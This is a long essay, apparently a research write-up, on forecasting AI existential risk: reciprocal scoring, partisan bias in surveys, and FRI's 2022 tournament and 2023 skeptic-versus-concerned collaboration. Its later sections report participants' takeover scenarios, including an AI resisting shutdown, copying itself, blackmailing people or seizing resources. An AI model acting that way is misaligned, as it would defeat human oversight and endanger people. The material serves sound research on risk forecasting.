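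Forecasters might also hold back information that they think the other team lacks. The proposed solution is large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of coming across a given article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers, so the organizers would keep team membership secret.

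The researchers tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021, in a pre-registered experiment with 1,284 members of the public. Participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups and offered each group five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a superforecaster panel. The control group's prizes were awarded by lottery, regardless of accuracy.

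Paying participants to match the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) worked about as well as paying them to match actual outcomes (ordinary scoring). On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median participant scored −0.52 with reciprocal scoring, −0.53 with ordinary scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Seventeen superforecasters who answered the same questions had a median of −0.87. Ordinary scoring did slightly better, at −0.61 against −0.51, on a secondary measure that covered the whole range of values each person thought plausible. That measure is poor because it adds up the squared distances of five estimates from the outcome, so a forecaster does best by giving the same number for all five.

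This is good evidence that people will make an effort to win a reciprocal prize. But the questions came with plenty of public data, and few participants can have had a stake in Sydney's weather, so everyone could easily converge on the accurate answer.

A second study used reciprocal scoring on questions that no event could settle. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19, with and without various government policies. Ordinary conditional forecasts could have been misleading because governments are more likely to order masks when deaths are high. A forecaster might therefore expect more deaths in a world with a mask mandate while believing that the mandate saves lives. The researchers avoided this problem by asking forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately and that nothing else changed.

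The two teams ranked 13 policies and packages of policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for lives saved in 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Their combined forecast put a package of mandatory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order first, with more than 40,000 lives saved. Later research by others supported parts of the ranking, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker support for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the best single policy.

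The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The 2021 count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two teams can agree closely about which policies work even when most of their members underestimate the death toll.

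### A panel's shared bias

Reciprocal scoring pays forecasters to predict what a group will say, so it may pay them to predict the group's bias. The model that Karger and colleagues use to defend the method shows how. Their forecaster loses α(*f* − θ)² for missing the truth, θ, and π(*f* − *f̄*)² for missing the average of the other forecasts, *f̄*. Here α is how much the forecaster cares about being right and π is the size of the prize. The best report, *f*, is a weighted average:

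*f* = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) / (α + π)

If everyone's information is unbiased, the two quantities in the brackets are the same, and the forecaster reports an honest estimate. They differ when the forecaster expects the others to lean one way. Someone who believes a risk is 1%, expects the panel to say 5%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should report (1% + 3 × 5%)/4, or 4%. A larger prize would move the report closer to 5%, whereas under ordinary scoring it would move the report closer to the forecaster's own estimate of 1%.

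Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect bias from people with excellent records, but some of their own forecasters suspected it. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and put the average difference at only 15%. As reasons, four people said they thought the other team might be biased in a certain direction, and seven said they had treated their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate.

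A bias that nobody notices is harder to correct, since everyone can report honestly, match the panel and collect the prize. Selection therefore matters more under reciprocal scoring than in an ordinary tournament, because the organizers choose the panel whose median becomes the standard of accuracy. Forecasters who had to match a panel of worried AI researchers would have reason to give higher risk estimates than those matching a panel of skeptical economists.

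Karger and colleagues cite a variant of reciprocal scoring that makes the leanings explicit. The work they cite identified four schools of thought about China and proposed looking for people who could predict what each school would forecast. A high score would show that someone understands the schools, without requiring anyone to treat one school's forecast as the truth. FRI used reciprocal scoring for questions about distant risks in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

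### Paying partisans for correct answers

Political scientists have tested the effect of paying partisans for correct answers, though mostly on factual questions rather than forecasts. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, and Democrats are more likely to say that inflation rose under Ronald Reagan. They may believe these answers, or they may give them to support their party. If they are just supporting their party, a small payment for correct answers should narrow the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

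In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) report two national surveys, conducted in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. They asked about facts such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of gas, and paid a random subset of people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. An error counted as congenial if it made the respondent's party look better, as when a Republican put unemployment too low. Without payment, 39.6% of partisans' answers were congenial errors and 28.1% were uncongenial ones, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points.

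In the 2008 survey, the researchers told another group that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. The bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with this free message. That is encouraging for anyone running a survey on a small budget. It also suggests that respondents had only a weak interest in giving biased answers, since they had little to gain from flattering their party beyond the pleasure of it. A polite request is less likely to sway someone whose salary depends on the answer.

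The same study found that incentives reduced bias mainly among people who knew a lot about politics. Without an incentive, these people were more biased than those who knew less, but the difference disappeared when an incentive was offered. The researchers concluded that many knowledgeable partisans had the information less flattering to their party, or could have worked it out, and had chosen the answer that suited their party. Incentives also seemed to work about half as well when the question mentioned President Bush, although that difference could have been due to chance.

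Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran similar experiments and found a somewhat larger effect. By Prior and colleagues' account, payment cut the gap between the parties by slightly more than half. In one experiment, Bullock's team also paid people for admitting they didn't know, and the gap shrank further. It seems that some partisans didn't know the answer and guessed in their party's favor.

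Partisans may know the answer and misreport it, or they may have no settled belief and guess in their party's favor. Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025), in *Measurement Gap*, think guessing is the better explanation. They removed the features of commercial surveys that encourage people to guess, and the partisan gaps were roughly 40% smaller. Gaurav Sood also co-wrote the 2015 study that described partisans as cheerleaders who know the right answer, a view he now rejects. If his newer view is right, a forecaster with no firm view about AI may supply the number that suits their side, and the organizers could reduce this bias by letting people say that they don't know.

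Later experiments found that payment had less effect. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, Peterson and Iyengar (2021) let people look for information before each question and paid some of them for correct answers. Peterson and Iyengar concluded that cheerleading inflates partisan gaps "but only modestly". Payment had no effect on the partisan divide in where people looked for information, and that divide matched the one in the same people's ordinary web browsing.

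*Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* reports a July 2020 survey that tested the effect of payment on a subject where mistakes could be dangerous. The 1,447 partisans surveyed chose a news article about COVID-19, read it and then answered a factual question. Without payment, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans in correct answers was 29 percentage points. Offering $0.25 for a correct answer raised accuracy by one point, which could have been chance, and offering $1 raised it by three. Republicans were 34 points more likely than Democrats to pick a right-leaning outlet, and payment didn't noticeably change which outlets people picked.

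The choice of topics may partly explain why the results differed from those of 2015. Many people have some idea of the unemployment rate and can answer more accurately if they try. The COVID-19 questions concerned ongoing disputes, such as whether official counts exaggerated the deaths, and someone who trusted a misleading outlet could try hard and still be wrong. The payments were also small. Erik Peterson acknowledged, in PsyPost's *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* (2020), that partisan divisions might shrink more on topics where being wrong has serious consequences.

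### Honest reports of slanted beliefs

Paying for accuracy narrows the partisan gap by reducing deliberate misreporting and careless guessing. Much of the remaining gap probably reflects sincere belief. Some of that belief may be motivated, but people who care only about accuracy can reach the same wrong answer if they rely on slanted sources, and these experiments can't distinguish the two explanations.

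In the short run, paying forecasters more for accuracy does not correct sincere errors. In the formula *q* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*), a very large *k* brings the report *q* close to the private estimate *p*, however the forecaster arrived at *p*. Suppose an unbiased reading of the evidence would put a risk at 2%. With a perfect incentive, a safety researcher whose career has gradually raised their private estimate to 10% will still report 10%, and a developer who has talked themselves down to 0.1% will report 0.1%.

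Payment could still affect motivated belief indirectly if it made people examine their evidence more carefully. In the 2021 scoring experiment, people who could win a prize for accuracy spent about 41 to 44 minutes on the survey, compared with 37 in the control group. Extra effort helps less if people devote it to sources they already trust, as Peterson and Iyengar's respondents did.

Repeated scoring is more promising, because it shows forecasters their own mistakes. People who lose points whenever they favor their own side have a reason to correct for it, and the geopolitical tournaments gave them hundreds of short-range questions to learn from. Someone estimating the risk of extinction by 2100 gets no such feedback on that estimate. They might learn to forecast next year's AI developments accurately and still have a biased view of where those developments lead.

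## The 2022 tournament that rewarded persuasion

The XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, paid forecasters for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy. That March, two of its organizers, Karger and Tetlock, and a colleague had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments were badly matched to the needs of people who have to act on such risks. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number from a black box and easier to rely on analysts who explain their reasoning. Paying for explanations might also bring each side's evidence to the other's attention, which a scoring rule can't do. According to Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), the XPT was supposed to produce consensus estimates.

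### The four stages and what they paid for

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI. Some of FRI's summaries swap the numbers of superforecasters and experts, but Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports AI forecasts from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80.

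All participants had to estimate the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The organizers had spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" covered anything from annoyance to extinction. In the XPT, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

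In the first stage, participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers, and wrote a rationale for each forecast. In the second stage, they joined teams of either superforecasters or experts on an online platform, discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. The expert teams mixed fields, so an AI researcher might be arguing with a specialist in nuclear weapons. In the third stage, the organizers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to deal with each other's arguments, and participants revised again. In the last stage, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and revised once more.

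FRI set aside grant money to pay accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants gave their own estimates and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Only the predictions could earn money. Hadshar calls the results the first incentivized public forecasts of existential risk from AI by superforecasters, but the estimates for 2100 that FRI mainly reports are the participants' own, which could not earn money.

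Forecasters could win prizes for persuasion only from the second stage on, when they had teammates. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and FRI gave the winners cash prizes. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the aim was to reward rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody could check whether rationales did this for events in 2100, so the votes showed only which explanations teammates found useful. A writer on an all-expert team could win votes with an argument that no superforecaster would accept, which would have been harder on a mixed team, where superforecasters also voted.

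### How far apart the two groups were

The medians for 2100 were as follows. For AI and nuclear war, the expert figure comes from specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
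| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |

FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that, in percentage points, the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. For extinction, the gap was 2.6 points on AI and half a point on nuclear war, but as ratios the two gaps are almost the same. Karger thinks the choice of measure should depend on how the forecasts will be used. In a cost-benefit calculation, an eightfold disagreement about a small risk changes the expected harm eightfold. Percentage points matter more to a government that wants to keep a risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

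Experts and superforecasters agreed about asteroids and other non-human causes, so the experts weren't simply inflating every small probability. But these risks also have the best historical record, which includes how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The two groups disagreed about risks without such a record. Experts might know more than superforecasters about those risks, or the lack of a record might make it easier for them to be wrong.

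Pandemic estimates are harder to compare because FRI left pathogens out of the main tournament and asked about them in a survey afterwards. Its funders worried that discussing engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information. The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and natural ones 0.0018%. Their extinction estimate for AI was 38 times their estimate for engineered pathogens. They gave engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance of causing a catastrophe and natural ones 1%. A biology expert who took part commented on Alexander's article that they had given a higher figure but couldn't convince the superforecasters, partly because the rules on dangerous information limited what they could say.

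FRI didn't ask about catastrophe or extinction from climate change, so there is no gap to report. In pilot interviews, climate experts had said that the damage would come too slowly to kill a tenth of humanity in five years, and that extinction was extremely unlikely.

The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and some forecasters may have allowed for dangers that weren't on the list. Even so, these figures aren't precise enough to quote to two significant digits.

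On AI, the two groups' estimates differed by a much larger factor for the near future. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, or 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. The ratio was 37 for extinction by 2050 and about eight by 2100.

The groups also disagreed somewhat about when advanced AI would arrive. The experts' median date was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labor, or would have transformed the world to a similar degree. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, so most of the disagreement must have been about what happens once such systems exist. On the economy, for example, the AI experts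 saw a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters saw a 2% or 3% chance.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. This counts against the idea that AI researchers exaggerate only the danger they are paid to study. Karger suggests that people differ in how fragile they think the world is, though he admits that the data can't distinguish this from general optimism or pessimism. Some people may also expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

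### Four months of argument

The teams summarized their discussions in joint rationales. Participants who thought the risk was low argued that AI progress might stall, and that killing everyone would be very hard logistically because millions of people live in remote places. They also expected regulators to step in, and people to be wary of giving AI control of critical systems. Participants who thought the risk was high pointed to how fast AI had been improving. They argued that people would hand control to AI because it was efficient, that an AI might act against humans to avoid being shut down, and that it might need to succeed only once.

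Before any discussion, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, and the experts' median went from twelve times the superforecasters' to about eight times. All the narrowing came from the experts, because the superforecasters' median also fell, moving slightly away from the experts' estimate.

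Karger puts little weight even on this change. It is statistically significant only if the forecasts were independent, which is doubtful because the forecasters had spent months reading each other's posts. He adds that news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured some of the experts. Across all topics, FRI found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

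Karger read the discussions as they happened and saw some people change a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had missed. Other discussions stalled because an expert deferred to someone whose judgment a superforecaster had no reason to trust. For example, an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%, and a superforecaster would reply that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

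Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*), offer an explanation for the stalemate. It is less puzzling, they say, if the participants had limited powers of reasoning and looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views than if they had been ideal reasoners who methodically weighed every clue about the distant future. Forecasters had less reason to fear being embarrassingly wrong about more distant events, which would allow motivated belief to survive in a tournament designed to discourage it.

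They support this explanation with two findings. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other people were about the long run. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither rules out alternatives. Someone who thinks AI progress speeds up further progress should expect the next two years to be fairly ordinary and the end of the century to be very strange. People who find an argument convincing may also overestimate how many others have heard it. And if distant deadlines protect worried forecasters from embarrassment, they also protect skeptical ones, so the same mechanism could explain why the superforecasters didn't change their forecasts.

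FRI also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found few short-range questions on which their medians differed much. This makes it less likely that a few years of events will show who is right about 2100. Avital Morris, who wrote up the tournament's lessons with FRI, lists the value of early warning indicators among the topics for future research.

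### Why good guesses about other people prove little

Among both experts and superforecasters, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every source of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this skill, which was measured by reciprocal scoring, gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The median for the top fifth of AI experts was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

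In both groups, the participants who were best at predicting other forecasters put the risk from AI well under 1%. This would be evidence that fear of AI is exaggerated if the same people are also better at predicting events. Hadshar considers such a link plausible, and there is some evidence for it on short-range questions, but nobody has shown that it holds for events decades away.

The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. The superforecasters scored better than the experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have already known what the others would say.

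A low estimate can also help someone guess the superforecasters' median without any insight into other people. Suppose two participants each assume that everyone agrees with them. One thinks the risk is 0.1%, the other 3%. The superforecasters' median is 0.38%, so the first guess is off by 0.28 percentage points and the second by 2.62. If the score depends on distance in percentage points, the first participant does far better without having learned anything about other forecasters or AI. The finding does show that the most worried participants had a poor idea of what others believed, which matters for persuasion, but it is very weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

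### What participants and readers objected to

Several participants blamed the format for the lack of agreement. Damien Laird said he had often changed his mind in conversation but wasn't sure he had ever done so in a comment thread, where people reply hours or days apart. He had wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind each disagreement. Another participant said in a comment on FRI's announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. Replies often took more than a week, and by then the participant had forgotten the details. The participant's teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and teams of three to five might have worked better.

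According to a commenter on the same announcement, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Karger accepts that this was a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, since the experts who stayed may have differed from those who left. He is less worried about the final estimates, because the people who stayed changed their minds so little. That is reasonable if the dropouts held similar views to those who stayed, but it is hard to be sure because they gave no estimates in the later stages.

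Karger says some of the tournament's conversations were excellent and others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He points out that critics can always say participants should have spent more time, and that the XPT got more out of experts and superforecasters than earlier studies of these risks had. He would now ask fewer questions and give the arguments more structure.

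Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, saw little evidence that either group knew much about AI that he didn't already know, and suspected that many of the changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind". He said many superforecasters saw recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who couldn't see how an AI could ever understand causality. This person began to see the problem as solvable after McCluskey pointed them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of cause and effect.

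Like McCluskey, a participant from the skeptical side complained of shallow knowledge, but among the people worried about AI. He thought most of them had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their arguments. Both complaints may be right, but knowing machine learning isn't enough to forecast extinction, which also depends on how governments and armies would respond. Superforecasters have a better record on such questions. The experts' knowledge didn't give them a clear lead on nearer events either. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

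Alexander also thought that many participants, possibly including some of the AI experts if they worked on something like robot arms, had never encountered the arguments for extinction by AI before the tournament. Even a clever person might not absorb those arguments in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. One reader replied that the arguments aren't hard to understand, since a child can follow the story of a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips, and that the superforecasters may have understood the case and found it weak.

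The wording of the questions may have affected the estimates more than any of this. FRI also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median estimates were 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. FRI then showed the same people the probabilities of some known rare events and asked again. Their medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause. The AI estimate fell 600,000-fold, though people had received no new information about AI. When FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people picked the lowest one that was left.

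An FRI employee, speaking personally, thought this would affect tournament participants less, because the experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is probably true, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be a 600-fold drop. As of September 2024, FRI hadn't repeated the experiment with either group. Until someone does, the ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates is probably more informative than the estimates themselves, though the ratio might also change if one group is more sensitive to wording.

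Laird, McCluskey and Alexander all thought that people with more time, better conversations or more knowledge might have come closer to agreeing, and better wording wouldn't address that objection. In 2023, FRI tested the idea directly by bringing together a smaller group, restricting the discussion to AI and having the two sides examine each other's reasons at length.

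## The 2023 project that paired skeptics with concerned experts

FRI followed up the XPT with an adversarial collaboration that ran from April 1 to May 31, 2023. It brought together 11 people who thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who thought the risk was serious. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the two groups changed their views only slightly, and they examine four possible explanations. A peer-reviewed version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

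### How the eight weeks worked

FRI picked the skeptics from XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had argued well for that view. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. It found them partly through its funder, Open Philanthropy. Several of the concerned participants had good public records on short-range forecasts, so both groups included skilled forecasters.

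The project defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The details affected the forecasts. One skeptic raised their estimate after realizing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came a century later, then lowered it after working out that an economy that small implied at least 85% of the population had died.

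The skeptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why advanced AI could make this century decisive, along with other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most also attended three one-hour question sessions with experts from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government research agency.

The two groups argued mainly on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group, which is roughly what Laird had wanted in the XPT. FRI asked each pair to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. Its staff moderated about 35 of the calls. After the project, everyone was asked in a survey for the best arguments on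 both sides.

FRI asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour. The median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics also had the extra reading and the expert sessions, and FRI describes no matching course for the concerned group, such as one on the history of failed predictions. The project was therefore a better test of whether learning the arguments would make skeptics more worried than of whether learning the objections would make concerned experts less worried.

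### How far the estimates moved

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical group, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptical group, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned group, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned group, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. At the end, that median was still about 167 times the skeptics'. The skeptics did not move in a common direction, since their median rose while their mean fell.

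Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and toward the end of the project many leading figures in the field signed a public statement about the danger. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now looked more feasible. Another went from 25% to 20% because important people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which the participant had largely left out of the original estimate. The project may have prompted that thinking, though the participant didn't credit any skeptic's argument.

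Of the other three, one had learned that they had overestimated how badly other species fared after humans arose, and one gave no reason. The third, partly because of the forum discussions, gave more weight to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. This is the only one of the six changes that clearly came out of the debate.

Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. One went from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering the period when AI systems would be gaining control but not yet clearly superior, which might provoke a conflict like those between rising and established powers. Another saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and thought any change would almost certainly be upward. Someone who expects to raise an estimate should already have raised it, so this skeptic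 multiplied theirs by ten, and later by ten again "with frankly very little in the way of logic". A hundredfold change on those grounds suggests that the order of magnitude of the smallest estimates means very little.

FRI had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating, so it is hard to say how much of this small movement the project caused. Small movements are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Such scholars usually have a joint study to react to, whereas FRI's participants had only each other's arguments and the news.

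### Whether each side understood the other

The hours that people put into the 2023 project are evidence against one possible explanation for the disagreement in the XPT, that participants hadn't spent enough time on each other's arguments. The closing survey gives some evidence on another, that they hadn't understood those arguments.

The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. They also saw no good reason to think AI would want to harm large numbers of people, expected humans to solve the control problem, and thought 2100 was too soon for AI that dangerous. When the concerned participants summarized the skeptics' case, they gave much the same list. The skeptics correctly reported that the concerned participants were worried about fast progress, reckless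 incentives and the technical difficulty of making AI safe. One skeptic, writing as a concerned participant might, complained of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. They call the evidence for this moderate in their summary and strong in their conclusion. Moderate seems right, because FRI staff compared the two sets of answers themselves, without blind scoring, and didn't directly ask participants whether the other side had understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants said their opponents had misunderstood them.

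The summaries also had gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute's list of what the concerned group said about the skeptics leaves out the skeptics' doubts about AI's motives and their view that 2100 is too soon, although a few individual answers touched on both. A reader who commented on the institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics' account of the concerned group leaves out that group's first argument, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. These gaps mattered because timing, motives and what has to go right turned out to be central to the dispute.

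### Different expectations for 2030

The groups disagreed about the next few years. For example, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, and the median skeptic gave 10%. But such a disagreement explains the dispute about catastrophe only if learning the answer would bring the groups' estimates of that risk closer together. In this case, the median participant in each group said the answer wouldn't change their estimate at all.

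One of the best questions the participants found was Karger's example, which asked whether an evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves and evade shutdown. FRI calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. Most of the disagreement must be about what happens after 2030, unless the participants missed much better questions.

### Different expectations for the long run

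Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The skeptics put the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. FRI called this "powerful AI" and asked what would follow. It measured well-being by how people in the median country rate their lives out of ten, which was about 5.7 at the time.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
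|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction through accidents or side effects | 3% | 0.01% |
| Humans use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Well-being below 4, mainly because of AI without human intent | 1% | 2.5% |
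| Well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

The concerned group gave the best outcome nearly three times the probability that the skeptics did, and gave lower probabilities to widespread misery. Its members expected AI to make the world either wonderful or uninhabitable, while the skeptics put more weight on outcomes in between. After the XPT, Karger couldn't rule out that general pessimism explained high estimates of several dangers, but it doesn't explain these answers well.

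The largest disagreements were about extinction, especially extinction that AI would cause without people misusing it. The skeptics thought some people would survive almost anything, so FRI also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned median was 32% and the skeptical median was 1%, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than the ones for existential catastrophe, which is true of their ratio, but the gap in percentage points is wider, at 31.

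The medians came much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included all the bad outcomes in the top six rows of the table. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that at least one of them would happen, and the skeptics gave 30%. They differed about when:

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
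| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The two groups may have had different disasters in mind, so their dispute may not be only about dates. For the period before 2100, the concerned group assigned most of its probability for these outcomes to extinction, while the skeptics assigned nearly all of theirs to misery or a halved population. FRI didn't ask for this breakdown for later periods, so a skeptic's 20% for the centuries after 2200 could be mostly extinction or mostly a surveillance state. The figures are also rough. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40% instead of 30%, which can happen with medians, and nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

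FRI also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

### Why four centuries apart

The skeptics expected powerful AI this century and then another 350 years or more of human control. FRI held follow-up calls with three of them. They and other skeptics explained the gap by predicting a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also thought physical skills would lag behind mental ones, developers might run short of useful training data, and societies might decide against using some systems or find them too expensive.

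Concerned participants expected capable AI to become dangerous much more quickly than the skeptics did. They argued that AI would speed up its own improvement once it could do the work of AI researchers. They also argued that it wouldn't need robots, because it could act through computer systems or bribe or blackmail people into doing things for it.

The groups also disagreed about what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics argued that it could have any of countless goals, few of which would require everyone to die. Blake (FRI gave all participants aliases) pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to kill them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no interference. They argued that an AI might take the energy and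 materials that people depend on, or kill people to stop them from building a rival AI.

A moderator pressed Blake on this, arguing that an AI that wanted as much as possible would be in a hurry, because the expansion of the universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and so it might remove any human threat early. Flint, another skeptic, said an AI in a hurry should just leave the Earth. Blake thought a superintelligent AI might be content with a few solar panels and some higher mathematics. No evidence available in 2023 could show which of them was right. The moderator then turned to something people could observe, and asked whether Blake would worry more if a real AI hacked into bank accounts to buy itself computing power.

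### Many things must go wrong, or many things must go right

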